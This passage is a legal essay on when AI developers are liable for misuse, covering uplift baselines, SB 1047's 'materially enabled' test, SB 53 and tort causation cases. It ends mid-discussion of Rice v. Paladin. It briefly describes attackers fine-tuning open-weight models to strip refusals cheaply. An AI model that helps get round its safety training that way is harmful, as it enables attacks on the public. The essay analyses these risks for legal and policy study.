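# Developer liability for AI misuse: did a fine-tuned model help an attacker more than written manuals would have?

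## The question and the concepts it needs

Developer liability for AI misuse is the question of when a company that trained an AI model must pay for harm that somebody else did with it. The person who did the harm is liable in any case but may be dead, in prison or without money, so the injured have reason to sue the company. Under one proposed test, the company did not cause the harm and owes nothing for it if textbooks, manuals and web search would have served the attacker equally well. A version of this test appears in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed.

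### A $100 million model and a $1,000 fine-tune

In a hypothetical case, a company spends $100 million training a large language model and posts it online, where anyone can download it. An attacker downloads the model and spends $1,000 training it further on a few hundred published technical manuals. He uses the resulting model for several months, then carries out an attack that injures a great many people. His victims sue the company, which had never heard of him.

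The lawyers will argue about whether the attacker would have succeeded with the manuals alone and, if he did need a model, whether another company's would have served him as well. They will also argue about whether the help he got came from the company, which spent $100 million on training, or from the attacker himself, who chose the manuals and paid for the last $1,000 of training.

The answers can differ. For example, the manuals could have been useless to the attacker without a model to explain them, while any of four rival models would have explained them equally well. The manuals are also both what he would have used without the model and the material he fed into it. The company can therefore cite them as proof both that he needed no help and that the help was his own. These defences are in tension, because if he needed no help, he did not need his own fine-tune either.

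### Models, weights and the price of changing them

A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan's 2026 article on how American injury law applies to AI companies, starts with the equation y = 3x + 1. That equation uses two numbers, 3 and 1, to turn x into y. A language model uses billions or trillions of such numbers, called weights or parameters.

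The weights start out more or less random, and training sets them. A program feeds the model the opening words of a sentence, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. It repeats this across a large share of the text on the internet. The company then trains the model further on examples of good answers, and often on examples of refusals so that the model will decline to give advice on making weapons.

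What the company finally releases is the base model: the model as its original developer trained and released it, before anyone else changed it. (Engineers often keep the phrase for an earlier stage, before the model has learned to answer questions. For liability, the line that matters runs between what the company did and what other people did afterwards.)

Companies release models in two main ways. With a closed model, users send their questions to the company's computers, and the company can watch for suspicious requests and cut people off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on a private machine, where the company cannot monitor them. The company cannot take the weights back. Anyone who has them can also train the model to stop refusing requests, which according to Ramakrishnan takes only "a modicum of technical sophistication". He writes that researchers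 are trying to build refusals that survive such training but have not yet succeeded.

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on extra data. The procedure is much the same as the original training, but it starts from finished weights and uses far fewer examples. The resulting model is called a fine-tune. In the hypothetical case, fine-tuning could have added the content of the manuals to the weights, or removed the model's refusals and let the attacker use what the base model had already learned from the internet, or both. Only the first would add knowledge to the model, and the $1,000 bill doesn't show which happened.

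The small size of that bill follows from how training costs arise. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb puts it at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens of text that the model reads, a token being a word or a piece of one. Give the base model one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens, and the product is about 10²⁶ operations. At a price of one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, that comes to $100 million. (Senate Bill No. 1047 would have applied to models above these same two figures.)

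A few hundred manuals might hold 50 million tokens. Training the same trillion-weight model on that text three times takes about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, or $900. The model is as large as before, so the whole saving comes from using less text. The attacker's run covers less than a hundred-thousandth of the text that the company's run covered, because the company had already paid for the rest of the training. These figures cover only computing, and including salaries, failed experiments and data gathering would widen the gap.

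Ramakrishnan notes that minimal fine-tuning often greatly raises a model's score on a given task, and that the best ways to draw out a model's abilities may be discovered only after its release.

### What a negligence claim requires

In the United States, the victims would most likely sue for negligence, which is part of tort law, the civil law on injuries. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. It is unsettled whether a model also counts as a "product", which would bring in separate rules, and the answer may differ from state to state.

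To win a negligence claim, a claimant must prove four things: duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a café worker mops the floor without putting out a warning sign, and a customer slips and breaks her wrist. The café owes its customers reasonable care (duty). It left a wet floor unmarked (breach). The missing sign led to the fall (causation), which broke her wrist (damage).

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes the duty as a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. A company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who are not its customers and have no contract with it. Courts limit the duty in some settings, and whether it covers harm that a criminal does with a company's model is still an open question.

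Breach means failing to take that care. *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), the state's standard jury instruction, treats a person as negligent if they do something a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or fail to do something such a person would do.

Courts usually assess causation with the but-for test. They consider whether the victim would have suffered the same harm without the defendant's act. If she would have, the act was not a but-for cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains the test's appeal by noting that people who assign blame care whether the defendant made a difference to the outcome. The test gives odd results when each of two causes was enough on its own to produce the harm, and courts have special rules for those cases. A second requirement, proximate cause, excludes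 harms whose link to the act is too remote or freakish.

The café case also shows how to choose the right comparison, which matters a great deal for AI. The customer has to show that the café's carelessness caused her fall. The café was careless in failing to put out a sign, not in mopping, so the right comparison is with a wet floor and a sign, not a dry one. If she was reading her phone and would have walked past a sign, the café's carelessness made no difference and her claim fails.

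The $100 million model raises the same difficulty, and the comparison depends on what the victims say the company did wrong. If they say it should never have published the weights, a court must imagine the attacker without that download, with only his manuals, a search engine and whatever other models he could get. If they say publishing was acceptable but the safeguards were too weak, the court must imagine him downloading a better-protected version. The weakness of the original safeguards made no difference if he could have stripped the better ones for the same $1,000.

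van der Merwe and colleagues give an example of misuse in which a criminal builds a computer worm. He could not have done so without the AI system, or if the system had carried reasonably effective safeguards. The "or" joins two separate comparisons, and a company could lose on one and win on the other.

### Uplift, and why it needs a baseline

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a task, or reduces the time, money or effort the task takes, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is whatever the person is assumed to have without the model, such as manuals, web search, a hired expert or another model.

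*Chance.* *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) expresses uplift in the chance of success as a quotient:

uplift = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success at baseline

Statisticians call such a quotient a risk ratio. A value of 1 means the model made no difference. Subtracting one chance from the other is also useful, because a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 triples the chance of success but still leaves failure nearly certain.

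Both calculations require a baseline. Suppose the attacker had a 12% chance of success with his fine-tuned model. This figure and the others in this table are invented.

| What he would have had otherwise | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manuals alone | 2% | 12% | 10 points | 6 |
| The manuals and web search | 6% | 12% | 6 points | 2 |
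| A rival open-weight model, fine-tuned on the same manuals | 12% | 12% | 0 points | 1 |

The model, the attacker and the attack are the same in every row, yet one person could correctly report that the model gave sixfold uplift and another that it gave none.

Researchers who study open-weight models use the related term marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the risk that such models add relative to technology that already existed, and finds too little research to characterise it well for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Companies also build baselines into their safety rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's threshold, which a model crosses if it gives non-experts "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" towards a weapon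 of mass destruction. This baseline is loose, and the review marks the company down for not putting a number on "material".

*Cost.* A model can leave someone's chance of success where it was and still save him months of work or a specialist's wages. Ramakrishnan has a pair of hypothetical cases that separate the two forms. In one, a model teaches a coding novice so well that he can break into a crypto wallet, which he could not have done before. In the other, a malware peddler who already has his malware uses a model to send far more emails, and so reaches many more computers. (Ramakrishnan's own point is that holding the developer liable in either case merely for releasing the model would go too far.)

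Lower costs matter partly because they bring in people who would otherwise not have tried. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which estimates losses from cyberattacks, therefore counts added attempts separately from their success rate. For the most elite kinds of intrusion, it assumes that AI attracts less skilled newcomers and that most of them fail. The average success rate can then fall while the number of successful attacks rises. If 100 attempts a year succeed 10% of the time, there are 10 successful attacks. If newcomers make 20 more attempts and succeed 5% of the time, there are 11, and the average success rate falls to about 9%. The model was a but-for cause of the harm to the victims of the additional attack.

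A model can also help an attacker a great deal without being necessary for the harm. Without it, a determined attacker might have paid for an expert, taken a year longer and done the same damage. A court could then find that the harm would have happened anyway, though the victims could argue that the delay matters.

### Before release and after a harm

People ask about uplift at two points. Before release, a company or regulator wants to forecast how much more harm the world should expect if the model's weights go online. After an attack, a court wants to know whether a particular attacker would have failed without the model. In a negligence case, the forecast bears mainly on breach, since a careful company would not ignore a large foreseeable risk, while the court's question about the attacker is one of causation.

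A forecast must cover every kind of attacker, and the same model helps some far more than others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) separates lone actors, who gain information and help with troubleshooting but still lack the skills for the physical work, from organised groups that can pool skills and equipment. State programmes may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, though even a modest gain could have greater consequences. A court considers only one attacker and may know a good deal about him, including his education, search history and conversations with the model. The model may have been decisive for him even if average uplift is low, and a high average does little to support the victims' claim if he already had a doctorate in the subject.

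The baseline also changes between the model's release and the attack, since a model that had no equal when it was released may have several by the time of the attack. The attacker's fine-tuned version did not exist when the company ran its tests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each open-weight release with existing tools and models, but warns that this comparison does not establish how much harm the release could cause later, since others may fine-tune away its protections.

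A bill from the California Legislature would have required developers to set out, before training began, how they would test for unreasonable risk, including the risk from later fine-tunes. It separately defined which harms a model had "caused or materially enabled".

Lawsuits over real attacks do not always reach the question of uplift. A woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argues that the case should be dismissed because it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A judge could accept both points without deciding how much ChatGPT had helped the gunman.

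## The case for charging developers only with what their model added

When a court reaches the question of uplift, the company can rely on the old principle that people answer for the difference they make. Suppose an attacker has a library book open at the page he needs, but asks a model instead because it is convenient, and the model gives him the same information. If the company had never existed, he would have read the page and carried on. A judgment would make the company compensate his victims for harm that withholding its model could not have prevented.

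The principle also affects what companies choose to release. Take some invented figures. An attack would do $500 million of damage and has a 1% chance of happening in a given year. A company releases a model, every would-be attacker starts using it, and the chance rises to 1.1%. The release has added a tenth of a percentage point, or $500,000 a year in expected damage. If the company must pay whenever an attacker used its model, it can expect to pay $5.5 million a year, eleven times what it added. It would cancel a release worth $3 million a year, and attacks would become only slightly rarer. If it pays only for attacks that would not otherwise have happened, its expected bill is $500,000, which matches the damage. (This assumes that a court can tell which attacks those were, which is often hard.)

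A model can repeat much of what a public library holds, and a rule with no comparison to written sources would also punish developers for that. Libraries, publishers and search engines may all circulate a chemistry textbook, and a lecturer who explains it well would not normally owe damages if one student in ten thousand turned to crime. If a developer owed damages for repeating the same material, it would have good reason to make its model refuse questions about chemistry and disease. That would harm students and doctors, and the attacker could still use the book.

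This worry came up early in the debate over California's SB 1047. A commenter on *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, feared that the bill's term "hazardous" would cover much of the material in California's public libraries. Another replied by quoting the bill's definition, which depended on how much harder it would be to cause the harm without the model.

Hackers use code editors, and nobody thinks their makers should pay for the hacking. Some opponents of SB 1047 argued that AI models deserved the same treatment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a commentary by a blogger who supported the bill, rejects the analogy because the bill covered only harm that the hacker could not have done by other means. A code editor doesn't meet that condition, and most models wouldn't in most crimes.

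### From "more difficult" to "materially enabled"

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and the California Legislature amended it ten times before passing it at the end of August. It applied to "covered models", which at first meant models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or expected to perform as well as such models. Later drafts dropped the performance criterion and added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

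The early drafts relied on the term "hazardous capability". In the text of 16 April, the California Legislature defined this as a model's capability to enable certain disasters, such as mass casualties from a weapon, that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" for someone without a covered model. This included any kind of help, whether the model supplied facts, wrote code or carried out the attack itself. "More difficult" could mean more expensive as well as less likely to succeed, and the drafters put no figure on "significantly".

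They chose an unusual baseline, an attacker who had no covered model from any company. A developer could therefore defend itself by pointing to books, websites, hired experts and smaller models, but not to a rival's equally large model.

Developers had to judge hazardous capability before they began training. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, explains that a developer could certify its model as safe if it could reasonably exclude such a capability, with a margin for error. A developer that could not exclude it had to adopt a list of safeguards. The definition included capabilities that emerged only after outside experts fine-tuned the model. At this stage, then, uplift mainly determined which developers had to take precautions.

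*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, shows a problem with making the comparison so broad. It gives the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. Because the robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife, the killings would not have been much more difficult without the model, and the bill might not have covered them.

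The example shows the difference between what an attacker could have done without the robot and what he would have done. If the robot's maker never meant to stab anyone, nobody would have died without the robot, so it easily passes the ordinary but-for test. It still fails the "more difficult" test, because anyone who wants to stab people can easily do so without a robot.

According to the committee, Wiener and the bill's sponsors (in California, the outside organisations that promote a bill) had wanted to exempt only information that people could easily find elsewhere, such as online. The committee's amendments therefore removed the general comparison and replaced hazardous capabilities with "critical harms" that a model had "caused or enabled". They also excluded harm from information that a model output if it was "otherwise publicly accessible".

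The committee called this solution imperfect. It gave AI companies some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. It also didn't account for the possibility that information on a public website had come from another advanced AI.

The June wording also left developers exposed because it dropped the general comparison and set no minimum for "enabled". A company whose model had helped an attacker plan an attack or write software, rather than learn something, had no comparison to use in its defense. In August the drafters added the word "materially" and two more exclusions. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

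### The three exclusions

The enrolled text is the version that both houses passed and sent to the governor. In section 22602(g), the California Legislature listed four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
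- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with little human supervision, in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

In every case, a covered model or a derivative of one, including a cheap fine-tune, had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. Section 22602(g)(2) set out three exclusions, in paragraphs (A) to (C), and a developer needed only one of them.

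Paragraph (A) excluded harm from information in a model's output if that information was "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that the bill therefore covered only "marginal risks" and not "bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable". The drafters added the ordinary-person standard in August. Calvin gives the example of an expert synthesis of obscure virology papers, which the bill would still have covered even though every paper was public. People still disagree about how much an ordinary person can find.

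The other sources in paragraph (A) could include smaller models but not covered models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in June 2024 that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing needed for the bill to cover them. On that estimate, any information an ordinary person could have got from a chatbot then on the market counted as publicly accessible. Paragraph (A) applied only to information, so it did not protect the maker of a robot that stabbed someone, or of a model that broke into a power grid by itself.

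Paragraph (B) excluded harm caused by a covered model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to what the other software could do. Suppose a gang adds a language model to malware it already has and shuts down several hospitals, using the model only to translate its ransom notes. The malware would have shut down the hospitals without the model, so the bill would not cover the harm. The bill would cover it if the model had found the security flaw that let the malware in.

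Paragraph (C) excluded harm that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model had not caused or materially enabled. The definition already required the model to have caused or enabled the harm, and paragraph (C) applied a similar test to the company's conduct rather than the model's output. The word "storage", for example, covers theft. A company that guarded its weights badly might have materially enabled what a thief did with them, even though it never released the model.

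The definition applied before release as well as after an attack, because the bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer assessing that risk could therefore ignore instructions that anyone could look up and concentrate on what its model would add.

### Two comparisons in one definition

Under paragraph (A), a court would have compared the model's information with what books, websites and smaller models offered, but under paragraph (C), it would have compared what the attacker did with what he could have done if the developer had never built or released its model.

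Calvin illustrates paragraph (C) with the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model until it is highly dangerous. If the criminal could "just as easily" have made a dangerous model from scratch, and access to the developer's model did not help him, the developer did not cause or materially enable the harm. Calvin adds that ordinary tort law would reach the same result and that the amendment was meant to leave that law unchanged.

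Paragraphs (A) and (C) can give opposite answers about the same attack. Suppose a model gives an attacker a recipe that anyone could have found online in an afternoon, but he is lazy and would have given up looking. Paragraph (A) excludes the harm because an ordinary person could have found the recipe, even though the model was a but-for cause of the attack. Now suppose a model gives a virologist a synthesis that no layman could have assembled, but which she had already worked out herself. Paragraph (A) does not help the developer in this case, but paragraph (C) does because she would have attacked anyway.

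Paragraph (C) also leaves open the difficult question of whether rival models count in the comparison. The attacker who spent $1,000 fine-tuning a $100 million model could not have trained anything similar from scratch, so on a literal reading of Calvin's example the company has no defence. But he might have downloaded another company's model. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes the comparison more broadly, as whether the attacker could "have just caused the harm anyway", which would include using a rival's model.

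The enrolled text fits the broader reading better. Paragraph (A) expressly ruled out other covered models as alternative sources, but paragraph (C) did not, and a court could infer that the drafters would have included that limit if they had wanted it. The result would have been odd, because a company could have excused the release of its model by showing that a rival's large model offered the same information, but could not have excused the information itself on that ground.

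### How much help was enough

The bill did not define "materially". Its supporters explained the word in ways that sound alike but would sometimes have led to different verdicts.

The bill's sponsors tied this limit to ordinary causation. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often look at whether the developer's act was a but-for cause of the harm. On this view, the test is whether the attack would have failed without the model's help, however large or small that help was.

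Mowshowitz reads "materially enable" as a significant contribution that provides the means for the harm. He writes that it must be "robust and counterfactually important to the outcome", meaning important compared with what would have happened otherwise. He adds that the attacker must have had no alternative means. A small hint that happened to be decisive would satisfy the sponsors' version but perhaps not his.

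Another supporter, who read the whole bill before signing a letter in its favour and checked the legal terms with a law professor, took "materially" to mean that the harm would not have happened without the model. On this reading, a model's advice would not count if a terrorist could have got the same advice from Google. Halving the cost of a bioweapon probably would not count either, because a determined terrorist would pay double, but cutting the cost a hundredfold probably would. Advice would probably also count if the terrorist could not have bought it from any human expert because they would all have refused on moral grounds.

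These multiples are useful for guessing how often a model will be decisive, but not for determining whether it was decisive in a particular case. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 without the model, and money is the attacker's only obstacle.

| Attacker's budget | Cost with the model | Was the model a but-for cause? | Would the size of the saving count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $50,000 (half) | Yes | Probably not |
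| $200,000 | $50,000 (half) | No | Probably not |
| $60,000 | $1,000 (a hundredth) | Yes | Probably |
| $200,000 | $1,000 (a hundredth) | No | Probably |

The two approaches disagree in the first and last rows. The poorer attacker could not have acted without the model, even though it only halved his costs, while the richer one could have afforded the extra $99,000. The model is decisive for anyone whose budget lies between the cost with the model and the cost without it. That range is $50,000 to $100,000 if the model halves the cost, and $1,000 to $100,000 if it cuts the cost a hundredfold. A larger cut therefore brings in more people, which is why it seems more "material" to someone thinking about terrorists in general. A court would have been judging one attacker, and might have had evidence of what he could afford.

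Lawyers for the victims could have argued that "materially enabled" required only but-for causation, a weaker reading than any of these. But the word "caused" would already have covered that, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant. The lawyers would probably have replied that "caused" applies to a model that attacks by itself, and "materially enabled" to one that helps a person attack. Calvin's statement that the amendment left ordinary tort law in place supports the sponsors' reading, which was probably the better one, although a sponsor's note does not bind a judge.

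### Why uplift alone did not make a developer liable

A developer would not automatically have been liable even if its model had been decisive in an attack. Section 22603 required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and the attorney general could sue only over a violation of the bill. Earlier drafts had required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Calvin explains that the drafters changed this in August because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) adds that reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent and that tort law already required it of AI developers.

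Mowshowitz stresses that the harm must have resulted from the developer's failure to take care, and not merely from its model. This makes the comparison stricter because, as with the café's wet floor, we have to ask what would have happened if the company had been careful, rather than if it had not existed.

Suppose a company tests its model thoroughly, finds nothing dangerous and publishes the weights. Three years later, someone invents a much better way of connecting models to other software, and an attacker uses it with the old weights to make a weapon he could never have made otherwise. The uplift could hardly be greater, but the company is probably not liable, because a reasonable developer could not have foreseen the invention.

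The situation is different when a company knew how easily its safeguards could be removed, because it could not then claim to be surprised when someone removed them. Brookings reports that a committed person could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. It accepts that a jury might find it careless to release a model with dangerous capabilities and no restrictions.

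The California Legislature gave courts four things to consider when judging a developer's care, none of them conclusive:

- the quality of its written safety protocol;
- whether it had followed the protocol;
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks.

A developer that failed to take care, and whose violation led to death, injury or damage, faced a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. If that computing cost $100 million, the limit was $10 million. The limit rose to 30% for later violations. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

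The bill left other laws in place, so victims could still have brought their own negligence claims, and its exclusions would not have protected a company against those. A judge in such a case would have applied the ordinary rules on causation, which resemble paragraph (C) but contain no fixed exemption for public information like the one in paragraph (A).

### The veto and the wording that survived

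Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, so the test never became law and no court has interpreted "materially enabled" as the bill used it. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He did not mention causation, public information or uplift, so the veto does not show what he thought of the test.

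His point about smaller models does bear on paragraph (A), though, because that paragraph counted them among the public sources. If smaller models became as dangerous as he feared, an attacker could have gotten more and more of a large model's information from a small one, and the exclusion would have covered more with every release.

California enacted a successor, SB 53, a year later. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, shows that the definition of "catastrophic risk" keeps versions of paragraphs (A) and (B). Information does not count if the public can get it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. The definition no longer refers to an ordinary person. A foundation model is a general-purpose model of any size, so a company can no longer cite information that the attacker would have got from smaller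 general-purpose models.

SB 53 has no direct equivalent of paragraph (C). It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the developer's own activities will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This test is arguably easier to satisfy than the but-for reading of "materially enabled", because a contribution can be material without being necessary.

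Under SB 53, the definition determines what the largest developers must assess, publish and report to the state. The act penalizes developers for breaking those rules, but it does not make them pay for an attack. A company arguing that its model added nothing, as OpenAI has done in court, has to rely on ordinary tort law.

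## The case for liability even when the information was available elsewhere

Ordinary tort law sometimes makes a wrongdoer pay for harm that would have happened without him. Critics who think the uplift test excuses too many developers can start from those cases, which show that "it would have happened anyway" is not a complete defence.

### The two fires

In *Anderson v. Minneapolis*, a 1920 Minnesota case, sparks from a railway engine started a fire that merged with another of unknown origin and burned the plaintiff's property. The other fire could have done all the damage by itself, so the railway was not a but-for cause, but the court treated it as a cause anyway. Kohn (2022), in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, explains that the case has long stood for the rule that a wrongdoer can be liable when his act was only one of several sufficient causes.

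Without this rule, a victim could recover nothing because two people were careless instead of one. Suppose two campers each carelessly start a fire, and either fire alone would have burned down a cabin. Each camper can truthfully say that the cabin would have burned without him. If a court accepted this excuse from both, the owner would get nothing, although she could have recovered her whole loss if only one of them had been careless. Open Casebook's *Causation*, a set of teaching materials for law students, gives this absurd result as the reason courts tend to reject the excuse.

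The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and academics, publishes influential summaries of American law called Restatements. Section 26 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts contains the ordinary but-for test. Section 27 contains the exception, under which, if several acts occur and each alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause.

Suppose an attacker works from both a manual and a model's instructions, and either alone would have been enough to carry out the attack. The company argues that its model made no difference because he also had the manual. The victims can reply that the railway made the same argument and lost.

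In *Major v. R.J. Reynolds*, a 2017 tobacco case, a California court held that the rule also covers three or more causes when some of them would have been enough without the rest. The notes to the state's jury instruction on causation, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), cite the case. An attacker might draw on a manual, a hired chemist and a model when any two would have been enough. He would still have succeeded if any one of them had been missing, so none is a but-for cause, but all three could count as causes under *Major*.

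### Whether an unread manual is a second fire

In most arguments about uplift, the attacker did not use the manual. The company says only that he could have.

Because of that difference, the rule probably does not apply. Section 27 covers acts that "occur", and California's version covers forces "operating at the same time". The previous Restatement, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Putting the 'but for' Back into Concurrent Causation*, required two forces that were "actively operating". A manual that the attacker never opened could have contributed to the harm, but it was not operating.

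The court therefore returns to the but-for test, which the company prefers. The company could still lose, because the test depends on what this attacker would have done without the model, not what he could have done, as with the lazy attacker.

| What the attacker did with the manual | Is the manual a second cause? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Used it together with the model, when either was enough | Yes | The victims can invoke section 27 |
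| Never opened it, but would have used it successfully without the model | No | The company has a but-for defence |
| Never opened it, and without the model would have given up or failed | No | The model was a but-for cause |
| Learned everything from it before he tried the model | Yes, and the only one | The model did nothing, so the company is not liable |

In the first two rows, a company may be more exposed to liability if the attacker studied the manual than if he never read it, even though studying it is better evidence that he could have managed without the model. Critics can say that this makes liability depend on whether the attacker happened to read the manual. Defenders of the test can answer that section 27 exists for harms with several actual causes, each sufficient on its own, and that a manual the attacker never read was not a cause.

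They can also say that the first row will rarely occur. The victims would have to prove that the model's help was sufficient without the manual, and people who use two sources usually do so because each fills gaps in the other. But if the attacker needed both, the model was a but-for cause, so the victims don't need section 27.

The relative size of the two causes may matter too. In *Kingston v. Chicago & N.W. Ry. Co.*, another case of a railway and two merged fires, the court stressed that the fires were of roughly equal rank and that neither had swallowed up the other. A company could argue that the two paragraphs its model supplied were minor compared with a 300-page manual.

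### When the other cause is innocent

The manual raises a further difficulty because publishing it was probably lawful, whereas both campers had done wrong. If lightning had started one of the fires, the remaining camper could argue that the owner would have lost her cabin even if everybody had behaved well.

Lawyers disagree about whether a defendant should be excused when the other cause of the harm was innocent. The older Restatement allowed liability in that situation. When Kohn wrote in 2022, the American Law Institute was debating whether to bar it. She gives the example of a nursing home that carelessly leaves its staff without protective equipment. A resident catches COVID-19 after being exposed at the same time to the staff and to a fellow resident whose brain injury prevents her from understanding the risk. If an innocent cause were an excuse, the home could escape liability by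 pointing to the brain-injured resident.

Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, reports that the Institute's newer Restatement on remedies takes no position on cases where a wrongful cause and an innocent one operate at the same time. He thinks this is inconsistent with the surrounding rules, because a wrongdoer remains liable if the other cause was also wrongful, and the wrongdoer's moral responsibility is the same in either case.

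Sebok also describes a rule about timing that could matter more for AI. If a wrongful cause comes first and an innocent one would later have done the same harm, the wrongdoer does not owe for damage that would have occurred anyway. If the later cause would also have been wrongful, he owes for all of it. Suppose a model let an attacker strike this year when, with manuals alone, he would have struck next year. The company will say that the alternative was a lawful book, so it should pay only for the harm of the attack coming a year earlier. The victims will say that the alternative was a later attack, which would also have been a crime. Neither description is obviously the right one under the rule, and a judge might not apply the rule to an attack that never took place.

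### California's substantial-factor instruction

California juries apply a test that sounds more generous to victims. Under jury instruction CACI No. 430, they decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor", meaning one that a reasonable person would see as having played a part in the harm. Remote or trivial factors don't count, but the conduct need not be the only cause. California has used this test since its Supreme Court compared it with an older but-for instruction in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991).

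If an attacker had consulted a model every day for three months, many jurors would probably conclude that it had contributed to the attack, even if the same information was available in a library. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how ordinary people assign causation when AI is involved, notes that legal decisions about causation often rest on the same common sense people use elsewhere.

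But the instruction has an optional last sentence, which excludes conduct if the same harm would have happened without it. The Judicial Council of California warns that omitting this sentence may be a legal error. It cites *Soule v. GM Corp.*, in which a woman blamed a defect in her car for her ankle injuries. General Motors had substantial evidence that the crash would have broken her ankles even without the defect, and the court held that the judge should have instructed the jury on this point. An AI company with good evidence that the attacker would have turned to a manual could ask for the same instruction.

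Judges leave out the sentence stating the but-for test when two independent causes were operating at once. A manual the attacker never read was not an operating cause, so the jury would still hear that test. The more favorable wording therefore does little for victims where they most need help, when the attacker could have used a manual instead.

The substantial-factor test helps plaintiffs more when the dispute is over how much the model contributed. California courts treat even a very minor force as a substantial factor if it actually caused the harm, and exclude only "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" contributions. A single decisive hint would therefore count, as it would have under the sponsors' reading of "materially enabled" in SB 1047. Under the companion instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant can't avoid responsibility just because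 another person or event was also a substantial factor, so on causation the attacker's guilt alone doesn't excuse the company.

Victims might ask courts to drop the but-for test whenever a harm has several possible causes. Defenders of the test can cite the Massachusetts lawyer Tory Weigand, who calls for restraint in replacing "but for" with "substantial factor". He describes the but-for test as rooted in individual responsibility. Almost every harm has several causes, so an exception that broad would leave little of the ordinary rule.

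### A publisher that meant to help

Some kinds of liability don't require but-for causation. Kohn explains that someone who encouraged or induced another person to commit a tort can be liable even if the harm could have occurred without him. *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, a case about a printed murder manual, involved the closely related wrong of aiding and abetting.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (opinion reproduced on FindLaw), the families of three murder victims sued Paladin Press, a mail-order publisher. In January 1992 James Perry ordered two of its books, *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors* and a guide to making silencers. In March 1993 he followed many of the instructions in *Hit Man* when he murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Mildred's former husband had hired Perry because he wanted the $2 million held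 in trust for Trevor.

Paladin asked for a ruling that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claim. To get that ruling without a trial, it conceded for this motion only that:

- it had marketed its books to attract and assist criminals;
- it had intended and known that criminals would use them to plan and commit murder for hire;
- the books had assisted Perry in these murders.

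The two sides also agreed that Paladin had known nothing of Perry's plans. It had sold about 13,000 copies of *Hit Man*, and the families conceded that it marketed the book to novelists, police officers and criminologists as well.

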